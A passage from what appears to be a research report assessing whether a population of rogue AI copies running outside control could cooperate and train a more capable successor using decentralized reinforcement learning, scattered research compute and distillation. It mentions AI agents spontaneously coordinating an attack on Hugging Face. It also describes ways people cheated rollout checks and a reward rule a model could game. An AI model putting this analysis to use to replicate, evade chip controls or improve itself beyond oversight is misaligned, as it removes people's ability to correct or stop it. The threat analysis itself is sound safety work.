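Exposing one node might not expose the rest. Wijk suggested that rogue AIs could divide into dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different security arrangements, which would make them as hard to eliminate as an insurgency. That could help a population survive, but training one model requires the groups to exchange updates regularly for months, and depending on each other in this way reduces the protection they get from being separate.

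Governments could also make chips harder to use without permission. Rahman favours a registry that records who owns each chip. He also discusses chips whose location can be roughly verified by timing their response to a signal from a known place, and chips that stop working unless the authorities renew their licence. He thinks a registry would be especially effective against scattered training, which is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. The same reasoning applies to a rogue population, although these measures would do little about older chips already in use.

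### Whether the copies would work together

The example assumes that 10,000 servers pursue one project while many others earn money to support it. Copies of the same model have the same abilities and similar habits of reasoning, so they may find it easier than human strangers would to agree on a plan and predict what the others will do. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face without anyone having asked them to, so large-scale spontaneous cooperation is possible.

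Training a successor would require the copies to cooperate for months. Each would have to give up considerable income or computing power that it could otherwise use to survive and make more copies. Any copy that obtained the successor's weights could use it, even if that copy had contributed nothing. Every copy would therefore have some reason to let others contribute instead.

Natural selection among the copies, which Segerie expected, could make this worse. A copy that uses its whole surplus to replicate will multiply faster than one that gives half of it to a shared training run. Selection therefore favours copies that don't contribute, unless the contributors can exclude or punish them.

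The copies might also disagree about what the successor should be like. It would have different weights and might not share their goals, so a copy that cared about those goals could see it as a threat. Copies with different instructions could each want a successor trained to follow theirs.

If each of the 100,000 rogue AIs in Ånestrand's fictional scenario had its own server and made a 10% profit, together they could just about pay for the 10,000 training servers. But 90% of them are busy earning money or carrying out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are trying to cause destruction. If only the 7% joined the project, they could pay for about 700 training servers. The population might also have far fewer than 100,000 servers, because many copies can share one.

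A single controller, whether a person, a state or one dominant AI, could settle these disputes by assigning some copies to earn money and others to train. The population would then work much like a company, and the training run would depend on the controller staying in charge until the end.

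## Reinforcement learning as work that scattered copies can share

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines much better than pretraining does, because most of the work is running the model and only a small group of machines has to update the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in 2025 on machines that strangers contributed. But the model's test scores rose by at most 2.2 points, probably because it had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. A population of copies training its own weights would probably also start from a model that had been through a lot of it.

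### One round of asynchronous training

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines first generate rollouts and then update the weights, so one job always waits for the other. Asynchronous reinforcement learning runs both jobs at once on different machines. INTELLECT-2 used a common algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. One round works as follows:

1. The training machines publish their latest weights, and the rollout workers download them.
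2. Each worker makes several attempts at each of its tasks. It can keep using its old weights until the new ones arrive.
3. A program scores the attempts, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on a piece of code.
4. The system discards any task on which all the attempts got the same score.
5. The training machines update the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the next round begins.

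The strength of each push depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so step 4 discards it.

The rollouts always come from a slightly outdated model. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that the model learned just as well from rollouts up to four rounds old as in synchronous training. But *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that distillation, in which one model learns from another, often needs fresh samples from the model being trained.

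A rollout worker needs only enough memory to run the model, which at 16 bits per parameter is about a seventh of what training takes. It sends back text instead of gradients. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per round. At 10,000 tokens per rollout and 4 bytes per token, the workers together would send about 160 megabytes per round, while a single set of 32-bit gradients for the same model is 128 gigabytes. If a worker drops out, the run loses only that worker's unfinished rollouts.

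Rollouts also take up most of the training time in reinforcement learning, over 70% according to *Part II* (2025), a paper on a training system called ROLL Flash.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open model whose developer had already used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. A trusted cluster updated the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware could generate rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes, so some contributors must have run many machines. The machines generating rollouts used roughly four times as much compute as the trusted cluster.

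Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbps. Enough checked rollouts for a full batch were ready 22 to 29 minutes later, and the training cluster took 21 or 22 minutes to process a batch. The team reports that, because these stages overlapped, the training chips were rarely idle.

Contributors could have cheated by running a smaller model or choosing easy tasks, so the system made several checks:

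- Workers recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator recomputed the fingerprints, up to 100 times faster than the worker had generated the text, because it could process all the tokens at once.
- The validator looked for tokens that the correct model would have been unlikely to choose, a sign that a smaller model had written the text.
- It rejected rollouts that stopped too early.
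- A fixed formula assigned the tasks, so workers could not pick their own.

The system penalized and removed workers that failed. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%.

The infrastructure was more successful than the training:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
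| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so even the largest gain amounts to less than one question. Jaghouar and colleagues think the drop in the IFEval score came from training only on mathematics and code. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) says larger gains would probably need a better base model, better data or better training tasks.

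### SYNTHETIC-2 and INTELLECT-3

Two months later, Prime Intellect recruited more hardware for a simpler job, generating reasoning traces. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 chips produced four million traces in three days. At least 736 of the chips were in data-centre servers with eight H100s or H200s each. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was too large for a single H100 server, but the software could split it between two.

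SYNTHETIC-2 shows that scattered machines can quickly produce a large amount of training data, but the project did not update any weights. DeepSeek-R1's answers were meant to teach smaller models. A population building a successor would have no stronger teacher, but it could check its own answers and train on the correct ones.

Prime Intellect planned to use the dataset in another distributed reinforcement learning run, but its next major model came from a centralized run. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token, trained on up to 512 H200s. Epoch AI thinks the run's success helps make larger decentralized runs possible. The run shows that the company's asynchronous software works at that scale, but Prime Intellect, which specializes in decentralized training, still chose a cluster for its most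 ambitious model.

### How long it takes to send the weights

Every worker needs new weights regularly, and this is the main demand on the network. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 512 billion bits. At 100 Mbps, the download takes about 85 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for a trillion-parameter model and for updates a hundredth of the size.

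| Download | Size | At 100 Mbps | At 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all weights | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 32 billion, compressed update | 0.64 GB | 51 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, all weights | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 trillion, compressed update | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

INTELLECT-2 took about 22 minutes per round, so weights that take 85 minutes to download are nearly four rounds old when they arrive, which is close to the longest delay it tested. At the same pace, the trillion-parameter model's weights would be about 120 rounds old over a 100 Mbps connection, so full downloads would be impractical.

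Compressing the updates 100-fold is realistic because reinforcement learning changes the weights very slowly. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights don't change from one step to the next. The training machines keep a 32-bit copy that does change, but most changes are too small to alter the weights once they are rounded to 16 bits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its 16-bit value changes, and a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. The trainer can therefore send only the few weights whose 16-bit values have changed, and the workers end up with exactly the same model as if they had downloaded everything.

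Miahi and Belilovsky measured this on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Other teams have found similar results. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates 32 to 54 times smaller, or up to about 100 times smaller with further compression. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) made updates 79 times smaller on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that only 1.85% of the weights changed per step in a 72-billion-parameter model. Their system came within 9% of the speed of a single data centre while using chips in up to four regions of the world.

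Ruan and colleagues also found that scattering this kind of work can save money. Sixteen chips rented by the hour from two providers cost $26 to $27 an hour, compared with $32 to $38 for a cluster with fast links and a minimum rental of a day or a week. Their system generated 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar as such clusters.

Companies already use asynchronous training for very large models. *DORA* (2026) describes training a model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of chips. According to Ruan and colleagues, the software company Cursor trained Composer 2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, on chips in three regions because no single region had enough capacity. These runs are distributed rather than decentralized, and the companies can buy better links than scattered copies might have. For example, *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous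 Accelerators* (2026) tests a system with a dedicated 20 Gbps link between its clusters.

### Smaller runs with strangers and home computers

The decentralized runs since INTELLECT-2 have used much smaller models. *grail-v0* (templarresearch) describes a Covenant AI project that paid strangers to generate rollouts for a central trainer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.7% to 47.6%. It learned about as well as a similar model in an ordinary centralized setup, although each result comes from a single run.

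Participants cheated in two ways. Some generated text with a smaller model and used the correct model only to produce the fingerprints. Others put hints or answers in the first few tokens so that the model didn't have to work out the solution. The project added a check on token probabilities to catch both.

*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, July 2026) reports a run for Pluralis in which 14 Macs in four countries generated rollouts for a single B200, which trained the model. The 8.3-billion-parameter model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. A typical weight update was 82 megabytes, about 110 times smaller than the full model. The Macs ran the model at lower precision than the B200, but their probabilities for a token differed by more than 0.2 only 0.08% of the time.

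Miahi also wrote the grail-v0 account and is the sparse-updates paper's first author, so these three results are not independent. Gensyn, another start-up, goes further with *RL Swarm*, in which people train models together peer to peer without a central trainer, but it uses models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

### Why adding workers stops helping

The training machines still have to hold the full training state. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 448 GB, which fits on one server with eight H100s. A trillion-parameter model needs 14,000 GB, which takes 22 such servers. At $3 per chip-hour, those servers cost about $12,700 a day, which is cheap compared with the 10,000-server pretraining run.

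The trainer must also keep up with the workers. In the Mac experiment, 13 or 14 Macs produced as many rollouts as the B200 could use. In grail-v0, participants generated three to four times more rollouts than the trainer could process. More workers would not have sped up either run, though a wider choice of rollouts can improve the quality of each batch.

Suppose a population has 10,000 rollout servers and, as in INTELLECT-2, rollouts take 4.5 times as much compute as training. If both jobs used the chips equally well, the population would need about 2,200 training servers. The real number would probably be lower because generating text uses chips inefficiently. If the rollout servers were a quarter as efficient as the training servers, about 560 training servers would be enough, though that is still a large cluster for a population to rent in one place.

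The population could use DiLoCo to divide the training among several sites. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this on mathematics problems with four models. They found that their compressed version matched ordinary DiLoCo and sent over 17 times less data for the largest model. They believe they were the first to show that DiLoCo works for reinforcement learning of language models. If it also works for models a hundred times larger, the population would not need one large training cluster, but each site would still need enough memory for the full training state.

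### Finding tasks that teach a strong model

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and that a program can score reliably. INTELLECT-2 used 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems, all with answers that software could check. In an earlier test, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when trained on an unfiltered set of problems, but improved a great deal when trained only on those it had solved between one and four times in eight attempts.

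If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Chance of solving the task | Useful groups | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 16 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

Harder tasks therefore need many more rollouts for each update, so scattered workers can do a larger share of the work. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this trend to make decentralized training more attractive. However, the model learns nothing from a task it never solves, however many machines attempt it.

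Scoring is harder for the abilities that would matter most in a successor. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but judging whether a research project was worthwhile may take weeks and require expertise that the model lacks. The copies could grade each other's work, but because they share weights, they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

Even a simple scoring rule can teach the wrong behaviour. In an early version of the Mac run, the model almost stopped searching because it earned the same reward for answering from memory. Miahi solved this by making 75% of the training questions require a search. The final rule counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so a model could also have earned reward by listing several possible answers. A population would have to notice and correct such problems by itself.

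### How much the models improved

The three main runs had very different results:

| Base model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 12.7% | 47.6% |
| LFM2.5, 8.3 billion | Biomedical search | 29% | 63% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 76.6% | 78.8% |

The large gains came from models that started out weak at one narrow skill. The Mac run also partly supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities. Before training, the model found the right answer at least once in eight attempts on 60% of questions. After training, it was right on the first attempt 63% of the time, so it had become more reliable at questions it could already sometimes answer. But the share of questions it got right at least once in eight attempts also rose, to 83%, which suggests that it learned something new.

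The improvement had slowed to about half a point per ten weight updates by the end. Even if it had slowed no further, another ten points would have taken 200 more updates, twice as many as in the whole run.

Repeating the process on an improved model may become harder. Jaghouar and colleagues found QwQ-32B less stable to train than another model built on the same pretrained weights. They suspected that QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning was the cause and that models might become harder to train after several rounds. This is a guess based on two models, but if it is right, it could limit a population's ability to keep improving itself this way.

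None of these runs measured how the gains grow with compute. A useful experiment would start from a strong model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, repeat the training with 1, 10 and 100 times as many rollouts, and test the results on kinds of task not in the training set. A large supply of scattered workers would be very valuable if the gains carried over to those tasks and kept growing, but most of the workers would add little if the gains levelled off or stayed within the trained skills.

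The evidence so far supports the intermediate view that scattered compute could improve existing weights. A population running a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could hold the training state on 15 well-connected servers and send each worker a compressed update of about 13 gigabytes. Sending an update would take less than two minutes at 1 Gbps, so slow links would hardly matter. The population could probably train its model to be better at tasks it could score automatically, such as programming. Producing a successor that was more capable in general would be much harder, and no decentralized run has yet done that with a model that was already strong.

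## Whether the research behind a successor needs concentrated compute

The cost estimates so far assume that the population already knows how to train a model better than itself. AI companies use far more compute to work out how to train their next model than they use for the final run. Much of this research consists of small experiments, which separate machines can run without communicating. A scattered population would have much more trouble running the large tests that show whether an idea still works near full scale.

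### Where research compute goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated what share of their research compute three companies spent on the final training runs of released models. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The last column is calculated from the shares.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Other research per $1 of final training |
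|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the training compute of several models. They are also shares of spending, which overstate research's share of the FLOP because research chips sit idle more often while people wait between runs or fix failed jobs. Still, if the 10,000-server run described earlier needed research in the same proportions, the research would occupy the servers for another 340 to 940 days.

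Some of this work divides easily among separate machines:

- In small experiments, each server can test a different learning rate, data mixture or model design, and it only has to send back the results.
- Evaluating a model and generating synthetic data only require running it, so they divide as easily as rollouts do.
- When a small run fails, the population loses one server's time. When a joint run fails, every machine in it has wasted its work.
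- Near-frontier tests do not divide easily, because many machines have to train the same model. They suffer the same losses from slow links as the final run.

The size at which a test no longer fits on one server therefore matters. Suppose the population plans to train a compute-optimal successor with 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount left in the 10,000-server example after Epoch AI's sixfold penalty. The table shows what smaller tests would require on servers with eight H100s, at 40% utilization and 14 bytes of memory per parameter.

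| Size of test, relative to the final run | Model | Servers needed to hold it | Server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 6 billion | 1 | 17 |
| 1/1,000 | 20 billion | 1 | 170 |
| 1/100 | 62 billion | 2 | 1,700 |
| 1/10 | 196 billion | 5 | 17,000 |

With 10,000 servers for 100 days, the population could run about 60,000 of the smallest tests, and slow links would not affect them. A test at a thousandth of full size would take one server more than five months, but ten servers using DiLoCo could finish it in about 25 days if they lost a third of their compute. The population could run only about 60 of the largest tests, even if slow links wasted no compute, and it would have to split each replica among five servers.

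### The case for a software feedback loop

If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, they might keep improving without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) examined this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the non-profit Forethought. They use "software" to mean everything except hardware, including training methods, data, model designs and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who can then improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

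Suppose one AI researcher makes one discovery a month, and two discoveries double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three discoveries, they finish it in 1.5 months and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months and progress is slowing down.

Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. It determines how long each doubling takes compared with the previous one:

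next doubling time ÷ previous doubling time = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go as follows.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast human research has grown. For image recognition, the field they consider most relevant, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought post-training and new abilities could each double the figure, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were also getting more computing power every year. They put the chance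 that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware at 30 to 60%, if AI can do all AI research and people do not slow it down.

The final range is centered near 1, so the data do not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The adjustments for new abilities and fixed hardware are also judgement calls, and each is large enough to change the answer.

A population could produce a successor even if r were below 1, since it needs only one round of improvement. At r = 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling took a month. But the one-month figure assumes an AI company's resources. By definition, when r is 1, doubling software quality takes as much research as the field has ever done. The copies would inherit most of the field's results, but a small population might need a very long time to add as much again.

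Training time could also slow the loop, because each generation has to finish training before it can help with the next. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. For a population whose first run took 100 days, the limit would be 1,000 days.

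### The compute-bottleneck objection

AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works without testing it, and testing requires chips. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson called limited compute "the strongest objection" to his argument. In the same article, Ege Erdil said automating the research effort would be useful but would not drive enormous progress by itself.

In a population of AI researchers, extra copies could quickly become useless. Suppose a copy takes one day to design a test and the test takes 17 server-days, as in the first row of the table of tests. Then 600 copies can keep 10,000 servers busy, and a million more would have no servers for their tests. The copies also run on chips, so adding more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments.

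Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that, with plenty of labour, AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs, choose the most informative ones and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. These researchers could also concentrate on prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which need less compute, and extrapolate from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

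The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was predicting how well a method it had already chosen would perform at a larger size. Choosing between two new methods is harder, since the one that does better in small tests may do worse in large ones.

Nobody has measured how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

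### Gains that appear only at large scale

The best evidence for the objection is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by training small models with individual improvements removed. At small scale, the improvements they tested added up to less than a 10-fold gain. The total was still below 100-fold when they included estimates for other improvements, such as better data.

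They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. To reach an easy target for prediction error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gave the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
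|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the total gain when gains are measured in logarithms. Algorithms would have improved about 2.1-fold a year for a developer working at the 2023 scale, but less than 1.5-fold for one limited to small models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones, and that a lack of compute makes such improvements harder both to discover and to use.

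This contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues fitted several formulas to published results and found that changes in how steeply models improve with scale had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Training it compute-optimally takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their 2023 figures extrapolate more than 100,000-fold in compute. Their totals are sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in slopes by 25%.

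The study's results also suggest that a population of copies could discover some large improvements with little compute. The Transformer's advantage was already 8-fold or more in tiny tests. A server with eight H100s could do 10¹⁷ FLOP in about 20 minutes even at 1% of its rated speed. Copies with one server each could therefore have found the most important improvement in the study, though they would have underestimated its benefit.

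The balance between model size and data is a better example of the problem. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI derived a rule for this balance from small models. At the sizes they tested, it was nearly as efficient as the later compute-optimal rule, but it became increasingly wasteful for larger models. A population that relied on small tests could make the same kind of mistake and discover it only after months of training.

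Scarce compute might also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. An AI limited to fixed compute might find methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories do. But academics have had good reason to look for such methods for years, and Gundlach and colleagues found less than a 100-fold gain at small scale over 11 years. A population of AIs would have to search much better than academics did, or try approaches they overlooked.

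### Evidence from automated research

AI systems already do a considerable part of the research at leading companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. In another Anthropic test, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

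Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms

- The return to research plays much the same role as r. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they set it at 1.
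- They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points.
- The condition therefore becomes 1 × 6.5 × extra effort > 1, which means that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers little or no measurable speedup in early 2025, while Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

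The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If the return were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, the threshold would fall to 7.7% and the reported 9% would exceed it. If the return were 0.5, the threshold would be 31%. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the feedback loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, but it doesn't rule out the loop doing so soon.

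AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for one of them, the run would still need half the original compute. Progress would slow until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

A test by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, shows a similar slowdown. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better. But the result is discouraging for a scattered population, because the agents'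 progress levelled off even on the kind of small experiment that such a population could easily run.

### What a population with little compute could study

The companies in these measurements have a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's research compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025, and reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. A population would pay about $2.1 billion to rent 10,000 servers for a year at typical August 2026 prices. A smaller population might have only a few hundred servers.

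The fourfold speedup at Anthropic is also weak evidence about such a population, because it measures how much AI helps human staff who have plenty of chips for their experiments. In a population of copies, AI already does all the work, so better models would help mainly by getting more out of each experiment.

The population could do much useful research on separate servers. It could tune learning rates and data mixtures, compare designs on models of up to about 20 billion parameters, test reward rules for reinforcement learning, and improve its scaffolding. It would also be unusually well placed to study DiLoCo with hundreds of replicas of a small model, because it would already have the machines.

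Confirming that the best results still held for a model of 200 billion parameters would be much harder. The population would have to test the new recipe and the scattered training method together, because a change that works in a single cluster might fail when hundreds of replicas merge their updates. Each test would take about a tenth as much compute as the final run. If the population skipped these tests, it would risk the whole run on an extrapolation.

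Copying other developers could replace some of this research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. But copying has not removed the need for experiments, which still use most of MiniMax's and Z.ai's research compute.

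Training on a stronger model's answers takes even less compute. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three days on one server. One such model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. A population with access to a stronger model could improve its weights this way with hardly any research. Epoch AI thinks the method mainly helps developers catch up, and the leading companies could restrict access to their best models.

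An experiment could test whether research done on unconnected servers yields improvements that hold for much larger models. Researchers would give AI agents 1,000 server-days on such servers and ask them to improve a standard training recipe. They would then train models with the old and new recipes at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the size of the agents' largest test. They would repeat this once with twice as many agents and once with twice as much compute. These repeats would be a cheap version of an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose for AI companies. If the improvements held at 1,000 times the size, a scattered population of agents could do most of its research on single servers. If they shrank or disappeared, the population would need large joint tests before training each successor. If doubling the agents helped almost as much as doubling the compute, running many copies could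 partly make up for a shortage of chips.

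## Whether scattered training could keep pace with developers

A scattered population would probably fall further behind the leading AI companies as long as those companies keep growing at recent rates. Decentralized training has grown faster than frontier training since 2020, but it started from almost nothing and seems to have slowed in 2026. The population would also have to train models better than the newest open ones, which it could download instead. A slowdown by developers lasting years would help it catch up with the companies and beat the open models, but the pauses that companies had announced by early December 2026 lasted only weeks.

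### How fast the two kinds of run have grown

In its 2025 review, Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing about 5-fold a year and were roughly 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years.

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

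At these rates, the gap between decentralized runs and the frontier shrinks by a factor of four each year. A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would close in 5.0 years and a 2,000-fold gap in 5.5, so Epoch AI's figure of 1,000 is probably rounded down.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last, because somebody has to supply the chips. If decentralized networks grew to between the size of Folding@home and that of Bitcoin, and runs lasted longer, training compute could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, it would reach that limit in 1.3 to 2.8 years, not the 3 to 6 years that Epoch AI gives. Epoch AI's figure fits fourfold growth, which is the rate at which decentralized runs gain on the frontier. Even after a 5,000-fold increase, decentralized runs would be about a twentieth the size of frontier runs, which would have grown almost 100-fold in the meantime. The shorter estimate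 therefore strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized runs won't reach the frontier this decade.

Later runs support the same conclusion. Covenant-72B, the largest with published results, used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, a 2025 run. Growth of 20-fold would have produced a run of nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. If frontier runs grew fivefold in that time, the gap between them and decentralized runs roughly tripled. This comparison covers only one year, and a single large run could change the result.

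Better training methods would not close the gap by themselves. Kryś and colleagues point out that the largest companies can quickly adopt any advance in decentralized training that improves on their own methods.

A population of AI copies might not grow at the same rate as volunteer networks, but it would have to grow very fast just to stay equally far behind developers. Rahman estimates that spending on frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar also improves 1.37-fold a year. A population that spent $570 million on the 10,000-server run would need about $2 billion for a run a year later and $7 billion the year after that.

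### How long a run can usefully last

A population with few machines might try to make up for them by training for longer. The trouble is that a long run ties it to the hardware, methods and budget it had at the start, while other developers' keep improving. Rahman uses a formula for the longest useful run that Epoch AI researchers published in 2022:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment, expressed as natural logarithms. Threefold growth, for example, counts as ln 3, or 1.10.

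The formula assumes that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later gives the developer better resources but less time to use them. If g is the sum of the three rates, the useful compute from a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT). A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second, and their product is greatest when T = 1/g.

Rahman calculates the limit for current growth rates and for a world under a treaty restricting AI development. Rahman assumed the growth rates for the treaty world after corresponding with the team that drafted such a treaty.

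| | Present rates | Restricted rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 1.37× a year (0.31) | 1.06× (0.06) |
| Software | 3× (1.10) | 1.5× (0.41) |
| Investment | 3.5× (1.25) | 1.03× (0.03) |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.67 | 0.49 |
| Longest useful run | about 4.5 months | about 2 years |

A developer can exceed the limit, but it gets less useful compute by doing so. The next table uses the same formula to compare runs that finish on the same date. Each figure is a run's useful compute as a share of what a run of the best length would give.

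| Length of run | Present rates | Restricted rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 96% | 32% |
| 4.5 months | 100% | 42% |
| 9 months | 74% | 69% |
| 1 year | 50% | 82% |
| 2 years | 7% | 100% |

At present rates, a two-year run is therefore almost worthless compared with a 4.5-month run that starts later. If AI sped up research so that software improved tenfold a year, the limit on run length would fall to about three months.

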